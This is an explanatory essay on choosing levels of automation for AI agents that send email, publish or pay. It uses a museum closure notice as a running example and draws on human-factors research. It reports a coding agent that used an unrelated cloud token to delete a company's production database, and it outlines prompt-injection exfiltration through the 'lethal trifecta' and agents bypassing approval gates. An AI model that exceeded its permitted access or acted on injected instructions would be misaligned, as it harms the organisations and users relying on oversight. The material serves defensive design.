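# Choosing the level of automation for AI agents that publish or act externally

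## Proposing and executing: the choice and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system with tools, which are functions that let it run code, search files, send messages or make payments, often in a long series of steps towards a goal that a person has set. Organisations that connect agents to mailboxes, social media accounts, payment systems and live databases have to decide how much of each task, and how much of the final say, to give the agent and how much to leave to a person. That division is the *level of automation*, which engineers were already grading on a ten-level scale in 1978. In the simplest case, the agent either *proposes* an action, which happens only if a person approves it, or *executes* the action without waiting for approval.

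Developers can make an agent more capable without giving it more autonomy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a decision for developers, who can have an agent with the same abilities and surroundings ask before every step or before none. A single agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different kinds of action.

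### One notice under four settings

Suppose a museum has an agent that handles its outgoing mail and social media posts. The heating fails, and a manager enters a Sunday closure in the calendar. The agent writes a notice to 4,000 ticket holders and a public post, but both give the day as Saturday.

If the museum has chosen *draft for approval*, the notice waits in a queue until a press officer releases it. A press officer who checks it against the calendar will correct the day first. If the press officer is off sick, the notice stays in the queue and the ticket holders hear nothing. With a *veto window*, the notice goes out after a fixed delay, say thirty minutes, unless someone stops it. Ticket holders then get a notice even if everyone forgets to check the queue, but the day will be right only if someone looks within the half hour.

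Under *send and report*, the agent sends the notice at once and gives the press officer a summary. The museum can then issue a correction, but some readers will already have cancelled a Saturday trip. Under *send silently*, the agent sends the notice and only records it in a log, so the museum discovers the mistake when visitors find the door locked on Sunday.

If the day had been right, the ranking of the four settings would be reversed. Silent sending would have done no harm, while the approval queue would have taken up the press officer's time and perhaps delayed a notice that people needed quickly by some hours. Nobody knows in advance which notice will be wrong, so the museum has to choose one setting for all notices of this kind.

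### What makes an action external

The notice is an *external action*, meaning that its effects reach people or systems outside the agent's own workspace. Publishing, paying and deleting shared data are also external actions. The boundary of the workspace can mean different things to different people, since "external" might refer to anything outside a corporate network or anything beyond the local machine (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside parties. A tool without labels is treated by default as able to change data, destructive, unsafe to repeat, and in contact with outside parties.

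Reading the calendar changes nothing, so asking permission to read it achieves little. Editing the draft changes only the workspace, where anyone can restore the earlier version. Emailing a ticket holder sends text to someone outside the museum's control, and the email cannot be recalled even if the director approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks an agent's reach in much the same order, from read-only access through drafts and pending records to final submissions and payments. It adds that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it.

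Even "sending an email" is too coarse a category, because the same tool can send a reversible email or an irreversible one, depending on the recipient. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They count that email as reversible because the recipients can correct a misdirected item. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message afterwards.

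Letting an agent read data can be risky because of what it may do next. An agent that can see private records, takes in text from strangers and can send messages outside may follow an instruction hidden in an incoming email and send the records to an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule against it that requires approval, once a session has read data, for any call that could carry data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. When they replayed recorded agent runs, the rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could tie to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. All eleven additional catches came from treating web pages as a possible source of exposure. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the rule produced 1,904 approval requests,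 compared with 1,895 under the other rule. No person reviewed the requests, so the replay measured pauses and not harms prevented.

### The properties that matter

*Reversibility* is how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The museum's mistaken post meets the first two conditions but fails the third as soon as one follower reads it. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes, each with a suggested setting. The last column below applies the classes to the museum.

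| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested setting | At the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Reading the calendar |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Ordering posters with a fixed cancellation fee |
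| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Changing who can log in to the museum's accounts |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or compensates for it | Never without explicit authorisation | Mailing the ticket holders |

Assigning tools to classes still takes judgment. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with help from an AI system, 75 ratings matched the existing ones and 67 were more severe. Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In trials where a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time.

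A designer can sometimes change an action's class. In one method, which Safin and Balta call *write staging*, the agent writes to a provisional record and a separate step makes it final. A veto window does this for email, since the message remains an editable draft until the window closes.

Reversibility does not measure the *size of the loss*. The museum cannot recall a wrong opening hour or a false accusation against a named donor, but the accusation could ruin someone. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a similar case in which a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person and social media amplifies it (OpenAI, 2025). It also matters *who bears the loss*. If the museum drops its approval step, it saves staff time, but ticket holders make the wasted journeys when the opening hours are wrong. An organisation that counts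 only its own losses will choose a setting that gives the agent too much freedom.

Another factor is *how soon an error shows*. A mistyped address bounces within seconds, but a wrong day in the notice may stay hidden until Sunday. A thirty-minute veto window helps only with errors that a person can spot in that time. The last factor is *whether one mistake can repeat*. A faulty template reaches 4,000 inboxes as easily as one, and if the agent then answers questions from its own notice, it repeats the wrong day in every answer.

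### What a reviewer stops

An *approval gate* stops an action until a person allows it. For example, the museum's mail system might hold any message to more than fifty people until the press officer clicks "release". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such a gate as the last of three steps. The system blocks whatever a rule forbids, lets through whatever a rule allows, and sends the rest to a person.

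A *rubber stamp* is an approval given without an examination that could have led to refusal, such as a click on "release" from a press officer who has not opened the message. Impatience is one cause, but the requests themselves are also partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports about agents and files, of which 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session. In 31 reports, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not let the user see what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A collection of reports cannot show what share of all approvals are rubber stamps.

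Two rates describe how well a reviewer works. The *catch rate* is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops. If 20 of the museum's 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the press officer stops 15 of them, the catch rate is 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good actions that the reviewer stops. If the press officer also stops 49 of the 980 sound drafts, the false alarm rate is 5%. Fewer than a quarter of the 64 stopped drafts are bad, because sound drafts far outnumber bad ones.

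Judging reviewers requires both the rate at which they catch unsafe requests and the rate at which they approve harmless ones, since a press officer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. In an experiment on approval screens reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the drop in unsafe approvals came when reviewers could see the evidence behind each request. A summary of the likely consequence came with a further, uncertain drop, but reviewers who had the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who had only the log. By the paper's standard, a screen that works by making reviewers refuse everything has not succeeded.

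The rates also depend on agreement about what a bad action is. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, a set weighted towards hard cases, and agreed only moderately on which were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The paper also models a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. In that model, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system safer up to a point and then less safe. This result follows from an assumption about fatigue, so it shows what could happen when a reviewer gets many requests, but not how often it does.

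Research on people who monitor machines supplies three more terms.

- *Out-of-the-loop performance* is how well people detect a failure and take over after a machine has been doing the task: when the agent breaks down during a flood, a press officer who has not written a notice for a year may not know which mailing list to use.
- The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time spent watching for them increases: after two hours of faultless posts, the press officer is likelier to miss a wrong date than in the first ten minutes.
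- *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong: the press officer has the calendar open at Sunday, reads "Saturday" in the draft, and releases it.

### Able and permitted

All of this assumes that the agent can't get past the approval gate without approval. Its instructions and the organisation's rules determine what it is permitted to do, but it can do anything its tools and credentials allow. If the museum's agent has the password to the mail account, it can send an email without asking, even if it has been told to ask first.

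In April 2026 a small company lost its production database because a coding agent executed a deletion instead of only proposing it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran a model from the AI company Anthropic, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental businesses. After running into a problem with a credential, the agent found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Brinsa, a commentator on AI and business, objects to calling such an agent "rogue" because the word does not explain how the software came to have that power.

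An approval gate works only if the agent's credentials cannot perform the action without it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) makes this a design requirement for agents that merge code into a shared project. The credential must work only through a component that checks for approval; otherwise, the agent can call the merge function directly and bypass the gate. Labels do not restrict what a tool can do, so a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol advise network controls or isolation for anything that needs a guarantee.

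### How often agents act beyond recall

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the traffic of customers who build on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

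Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and in manual checks it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser condition than an approval gate. The traffic comes from one provider, dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and includes an unknown number of safety tests with nothing real at stake.

The 0.8% looks small partly because it is a share of individual actions, not of jobs. An agent that reads forty files and then emails a customer has made one irreversible call in 41, or 2.4%, even though every job it does ends with an action nobody can undo. In the sample alone, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions. The two headline figures also don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a person in the loop, which is the number someone choosing a level of automation would most want.

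### Where a gate pays

Anthropic tells Claude to avoid both checking in more than necessary on simple tasks and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the balance between reviewing actions and letting them proceed as an optimisation. Let *a* be the share of actions that go ahead without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is then (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*), which is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) when that value lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is three-tenths of *c* and *β* is 1.5, the average cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed. When *h* is at least *c*, it is lowest when every action is reviewed.

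The formula assumes that review catches every bad action and that all actions are alike. In practice, review misses some bad actions and holds up some good ones. It is worthwhile when the harm it prevents (the chance that an action is bad, times the catch rate, times the loss) exceeds the combined losses from the reviewer's time, the delay and the good actions wrongly stopped.

Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that a duty to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Waghmare and Sufi would require authorisation for every irreversible action. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since "every action" includes reading files as well as sending emails. The remaining question is for which kinds of action human approval reduces harm enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

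## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the scales built for AI agents

The museum's four settings for outgoing mail match four consecutive levels on a ten-level scale first drawn up for underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of vehicles that search under water and recover objects. An operator can steer such a vehicle by hand or leave parts of the job to a computer, and the levels grade the possible divisions of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and later writers usually cite that version. The table paraphrases it and applies it to the closure notice.

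| Level | What the computer does | The closure notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The press officer writes and sends the notice |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every way of telling visitors |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent offers three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent offers one draft, which the officer sends |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent sends the draft once the officer clicks "release" |
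| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent sends the draft after thirty minutes unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent sends the notice and reports to the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent sends the notice, and the officer can look it up in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent reports only the messages it considers important |
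| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent sends what it likes, whatever the officer wants |

The steps are uneven. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers fewer options, and from level 7 to level 10 it tells the person less about what it has done. For external actions, the boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most, because if nobody answers, the notice stays in the queue at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

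At level 5 the system therefore proposes an action, while at levels 6 and 7 it executes one, although level 6 leaves a person some chance to intervene. In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action. The version from 2000 gives the person only a restricted time. A thirty-minute veto window might satisfy both descriptions on a Tuesday morning, but at two in the morning, when the press officer is asleep, it satisfies only the later one.

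A less obvious boundary lies between levels 4 and 5. At level 4 the officer sends the message from a personal account, so the agent needs no access to the outgoing mail system. From level 5 upwards, software has to be able to send the message, and the museum relies on the approval gate to restrain it. An organisation that can't prevent its agent from bypassing such a gate can still use the agent at level 4.

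### Four stages of one task

Almost everything in the ten levels concerns choosing an action and carrying it out. The museum's agent made its mistake earlier, when it took a Sunday closure for a Saturday one. Parasuraman and colleagues made room for such cases by dividing the work into four classes of function, each with its own level of automation anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic:

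- *Acquiring information*: the agent reads the calendar and the list of ticket holders.
- *Analysing information*: it works out which day the museum will be shut and who holds tickets for that day.
- *Selecting an action*: it settles on an email and a public post, with particular wording and recipients.
- *Carrying out the action*: it delivers 4,000 emails and publishes the post.

Grading the stages separately shows how little the word "semi-autonomous" tells a buyer. A supplier could fairly use it for any of these three products:

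| Stage | Drafting agent | Timed agent | Distribution agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: watches the calendar unprompted | High: watches the calendar unprompted | Low: has only what the officer pastes in |
| Analysing it | High: works out the day and the people affected | High: works out the day and the people affected | Low: the officer does this |
| Selecting an action | Level 5: sends its draft on approval | Level 6: sends its draft unless stopped | Level 1: the officer writes the notice and picks the list |
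| Carrying it out | High: delivers and retries | High: delivers and retries | High: delivers and retries |

With the distribution agent, the wrong day gets into the notice only if the press officer misreads the calendar. The drafting agent does all the work before the officer decides whether the message goes out. The officer can judge the tone and spelling from the draft alone, but can catch a wrong day only by opening the calendar, which repeats part of the agent's analysis.

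A mistake in acquiring information is even harder to catch. Suppose the agent has read an outdated copy of the calendar, and the approval screen displays that copy next to the draft. The draft will match the calendar on the screen, so even a conscientious officer will approve it. An approval gate at the selection stage can catch mistakes from the two earlier stages only if the reviewer can check the facts independently.

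### The order of the criteria

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a design procedure. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, then checks how it would affect the people who work with the system. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The designer then applies secondary criteria, which include the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If a level fails a criterion, the designer changes the level and repeats the evaluation.

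Suppose the museum sends sixty messages a day (fifty booking confirmations, eight replies to enquiries and two public announcements) and provisionally puts them all at level 5. Sixty approvals a day would leave the press officer little time for anything else, so on workload alone the confirmations have to move to a higher level. Putting the replies at level 8 would save the officer from approving those too, but when a journalist rings, the officer would not know what the museum had been telling people. Level 7 with a daily summary would keep the officer informed. An officer who only ever approves drafts of announcements may struggle to write one when the agent is down, so the museum could have the officer write one a month unaided.

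The secondary criteria then separate the messages further. Confirmations copy their details from the booking database, so errors should be rare and do little harm, and level 7 can stay. A wrong closure date wastes thousands of journeys, which is a reason to choose level 5. For a statement about an accident or a named donor, the museum might go down to level 4 and have a person send it. The same agent then has three levels of automation for selecting an action, all compatible with the same high level for gathering facts.

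Parasuraman and colleagues give similar advice in the paper itself. They define risk as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. For air traffic control, they recommend a lot of automation in acquiring and analysing information but little in selecting high-risk actions. They make an exception where a person would have no time to respond, as when a nuclear reactor has to shut down, but this seldom applies to outgoing mail.

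Putting human performance first changes the argument a buyer has with a supplier. If an agent gets 99 messages in 100 right, the buyer has to ask whether the press officer, or anyone, could spot the wrong one after reading 99 good ones. A buyer who started with reliability would probably conclude that the same agent needs little supervision.

### Five roles for the user

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single request, so a level for each decision gives little idea of how the user spends the afternoon. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, grade the whole task by the role that the user plays in it. They keep the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same throughout and give it one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. What changes is who does what:

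- *Operator*: the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps. It may suggest search terms or summarise a report, but it doesn't act on its own suggestions until the user approves them.
- *Collaborator*: user and agent divide up a plan that both can change. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take over the agent's share if it starts inventing references.
- *Consultant*: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking over or editing the output directly.
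- *Approver*: the agent does the work and stops for the user only before consequential actions.
- *Observer*: the agent works without asking, while the user monitors it and can shut it down in an emergency.

Operators and approvers are near opposite ends of this list, but both approve what the agent proposes. An operator has usually been reading the same pages as the agent and knows why it made the suggestion, while an approver receives a request at the end of a long piece of work that nobody has followed. The 1978 scale puts both kinds of approval at level 5, although the operator is in a much better position to refuse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless, and someone who clicks "yes" to every request without reading it still fits the definition of an approver.

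They also define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. An agent working for another agent could therefore have an approver without any human seeing the action. Policy writers who use "approver level" to mean approval by a human have to specify that.

It also matters who decides that an action is consequential enough to stop for. Safin and Balta, who adapt the five roles for public bodies, distinguish a *checkpoint*, which halts the agent at a fixed step whatever it has produced, from *escalation*, where the agent halts when it judges that it should not go on alone. Escalation saves the reviewer work if the agent can tell hard cases from easy ones. But the museum's agent showed no uncertainty about Saturday, so escalation would have let the notice through. A checkpoint before every mass mailing would at least have shown it to a reviewer.

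None of these roles matches the veto window. Its user is more than an observer, because a notice arrives before each action, but less than an approver, because the action goes ahead if the user ignores the notice. This gap hardly matters for a task like researching an economic question, but it matters for sending email, where the museum has to choose between levels in this range.

### Permission and capability

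The five roles are deliberately independent of how good the agent is. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, consider this a shortcoming, since an organisation gets no procedure for deciding which role is safe for which agent. Their proposal, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, has two scales. One grades what an agent is able to do, from C1 for a model that recognises patterns to C5 for a system that could run a whole operation. The other grades what the organisation allows:

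- *A1, "hands on"*: a person does the task and calls on the agent for single steps.
- *A2, "instructions on"*: the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- *A3, "eyes on"*: the agent carries out a workflow under supervision.
- *A4, "mind on"*: people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
- *A5, "mind off"*: people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

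Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which caps its permission level, so an agent at C3 can go no higher than A3. They then assess the risk at a given permission level and lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too great even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. They describe a data engineering agent at their own company that they rate as highly capable but deliberately keep at a lower permission level.

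A3 is the most important level for external actions, but it is loosely defined. An action at A3 must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of mitigation. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a repository as reversible, but not an agent's control commands to a chemical process. The museum can't recall an email, so it would have to rely on approval or mitigation. It could argue that sending a prompt correction to the same 4,000 people is mitigation. Levels 5, 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale would then all fit within A3, although they differ in whether anybody sees the notice before the ticket holders do. A museum that adopted these levels would have to record which of the three conditions it was relying on for each kind of message.

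The cap is also questionable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and they do not object to it. A booking system that emails confirmations cannot plan or reason, yet nobody would insist that a person trigger each email. Zheng and colleagues themselves grant that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling for each capability level. The agent only needs to be good enough for the particular task, and a general rating is a poor guide to whether it is.

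Safin and Balta instead pair the user's role with the agent's reach, meaning the data it can see and the systems it can change. They consider two very different designs workable under strict rules. One can update official records and send formal notifications, but only when a person triggers each step. The other scans new legislation around the clock without supervision, but can only post briefings to an internal dashboard. This pairing suits external actions better than pairing the role with capability, because even a highly capable agent can't send the wrong thing if it has no access to a way of sending it.

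### The case against levels

Engineers were arguing about the usefulness of levels long before anyone applied them to AI agents. In 2000 Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board called the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning. Shneiderman (2020) quotes both in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

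One complaint is that real systems don't fit a single ranking. In the cockpit, for example, pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off in many combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a working group report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had begun with rigid definitions of cockpit automation levels. After some experience, several airlines dropped the definitions and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone was finding the levels useful and got no positive answers.

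The cockpit example applies only partly to AI agents. An agent with access to email, social media and payments is rather like the cockpit, and has no meaningful overall level. A single email is simpler, because it is either held for a person or sent without one. The airlines' objection therefore doesn't apply if an organisation assigns levels to kinds of action.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, because this implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and also lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. Exceptions include airbags, which must work without human control because there is no time for it, and piano playing, which needs no automation because people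 want to do it themselves. At the museum, an agent could draft the notice, check its date against the calendar and list the recipients, while the officer could edit, delay or cancel it at any moment. This would provide more automation and more human control than an "approve" button alone. Someone would still have to choose between levels 5 and 6 by deciding what happens to the notice if the officer does nothing.

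Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object that levels record who does which task, when the harder problem is how the parties depend on each other. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes their alternative, "co-active design", which starts with the interaction between person and machine and analyzes their interdependence to determine what should be automated. Applied to the drafting agent, that would mean asking what the officer needs from the agent to check a date, and what the agent needs from the officer when two calendar entries conflict. The ten levels don't help answer either question. The critics don't agree on a replacement. Shneiderman explicitly rejects the idea of computers as co-active partners and wants designers to treat them as tools.

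Kaber, an engineer who had developed such scales, takes a position between the camps. His 2018 article started the exchange with Johnson, Jamieson and others. He conceded there that predictions based on levels had been imprecise, but he found levels "handy" and wanted more detailed ones that described how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They wrote that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, the concept itself was probably at fault. They also noted that the main body of supporting experiments consisted largely of laboratory tasks performed by students.

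### The trade-off that Wickens defends

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist and co-author of the four-stage model, replied that levels are useful because they lead to a simple prediction. He combines stage and level into a *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine does more of the work and more of the later stages. As the degree rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails, partly because they have lost track of what it was doing. Wickens and his collaborators call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues that simplifying this model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

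The prediction for the museum is that moving closure notices from level 5 to level 7 will make ordinary days easier and the day of a failure worse. This is a useful warning for a manager who has seen only ordinary days, for example during a short trial. It doesn't include the size of either effect, so the manager can't use it to judge whether the time saved on 300 ordinary days outweighs the harm from one failure on a Sunday.

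Researchers disagree even about the direction of the lumberjack effect for skilled staff in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of it among nuclear plant operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the study had not tested the effect properly, but they conceded that its application to complex real work "remains an open issue".

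The two sides disagree less about practical use than their tone suggests. When Kaber later arranged the competing methods by project phase, he put the original levels at the start, where designers list feasible divisions of work, and assigned most of the later testing and operation to other methods. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that the abstraction may fail designers after the conceptual phase. Both accounts leave room for levels in early discussions of what an agent might be allowed to do. Sheridan expected even less of theory, predicting in a comment reproduced in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

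### What a level can settle

A level can specify what happens to a draft when nobody responds. If the museum writes "level 5 for closure notices" into its contract with a supplier, both parties know that an unanswered draft must not be sent. The museum can check this by leaving a draft unanswered in the queue overnight. The level also determines whether the agent needs a way to send mail and whether the press officer is told about a message before or after it is sent.

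The choice of level depends on the message, its readers and the agent's record, so a scale alone cannot settle it. The quality of review can also differ between two organizations that use the same level. Suppose two museums both handle closure notices at level 5. In one, the press officer sees the question "Send to 4,000 recipients?" and two buttons. In the other, the officer sees the draft beside the live calendar entry and has to type in the closing date before the "release" button works. The first museum's approval step may only delay the notices. To check, the museum could disable sending, slip a few drafts with the wrong day into the queue, and count how many the officer stops.

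## Experiments on taking over when automation fails

Before the museum had an agent, its press officer wrote every closure notice. Now the officer writes one only when the agent is down or has got one wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same predicament among operators of automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

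Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced at controlling it by hand. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions won't work. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but they probably have less skill and a heavier workload.

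Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

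Bainbridge thought that an organisation could make things worse if it tried to avoid these problems by asking people only to check the computer's decisions. A computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can follow, so the person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that same judgement is a poor basis for overruling it. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The argument applies better to an agent that sets ticket prices from years of sales data than to one that writes closure notices, because anyone with the calendar can check the dates in a notice.

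Forcing people to pay attention doesn't always work either. Industrial plants once required operators to log instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. Likewise, a press officer who must type the closing date to enable the "release" button can copy "Saturday" from the draft without thinking about it.

### A navigation aid that stopped working

*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with examples rather than experiments. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of that argument. Their participants made route decisions in a car navigation task, most of them with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored knowledge. The experiment compared five arrangements, ranging from the participant deciding without help to the system deciding and acting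 alone. The middle three correspond to levels 4, 5 and 6 of the 1978 scale (recommendation, approval and veto), so the experiment is especially relevant to outgoing mail.

After a series of decisions, the expert system failed and the participants had to carry on without it. Endsley and Kiris timed the participants' decisions and measured their situation awareness with questions about what they had noticed and what they understood.

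Participants who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well than those who had made the decisions themselves, and they were slower to decide after the automation failed. These losses were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Participants under full automation had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but had not worked out what they meant.

The experiment cannot show a loss of skill in Bainbridge's sense, because no participant had practised the task for years and then stopped. The loss of understanding appeared within a single experiment, so a museum could see it in the first week of using an agent, long before its press officer's skill at writing notices declines.

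### Why choosing may preserve more than approving

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the alternatives and find a reason to prefer one, while someone approving a route only has to find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, in memory tests, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. Bainbridge suspected that operators might learn little about a process if a very good display let them take in its state without thinking.

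If the press officer has to decide who should hear about the Sunday closure, they will probably think of the ticket holders, then of the school group that booked by phone and isn't on the ticket list. But if the agent presents a finished list of 4,000 addresses, nothing in it will remind the officer of the school group.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, alongside monitoring. On this view, an approval step does not by itself keep the approver in the loop. But the navigation experiment suggests that it is still better than full automation, as does *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a study of twelve professional pilots. The pilots flew a simulator while they tracked a course, monitored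 instruments and dealt with targets. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilots kept the final decision on release, and they responded faster in the separate monitoring task. The comparison concerns how alert the pilots stayed, which is only part of being able to recover from a failure.

However, more human involvement does not always improve performance. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, at ten levels of automation. In some sessions the automation cut out three times, and the students had to work without it for a minute each time. With the automation running, the students cleared the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when they and the computer both proposed strategies. Bainbridge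 cites a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision and then had to check the computer's answer as well. An agent that offers the press officer three drafts of a notice the officer has already written would create the same extra work.

The box task also complicates the explanation that people stay aware of a situation by actively making choices. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, but that situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the options. Perhaps the students had more time to look around the screen when they did not have to pick the next box. Whether handing over a choice reduces understanding may depend on how people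 use the attention it frees.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments disagree, and most had few participants. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

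The experiments' tasks differed too much to put their automation on one numerical scale, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment. Manual work got rank 0, and a condition ranked higher if the automation had more control at a given stage of the task, covered a later stage, or both. The team then ranked the same conditions by how well people did. In this second ranking, two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

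Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Here it is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step up, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The table gives the average tau for each outcome across the experiments that measured it.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
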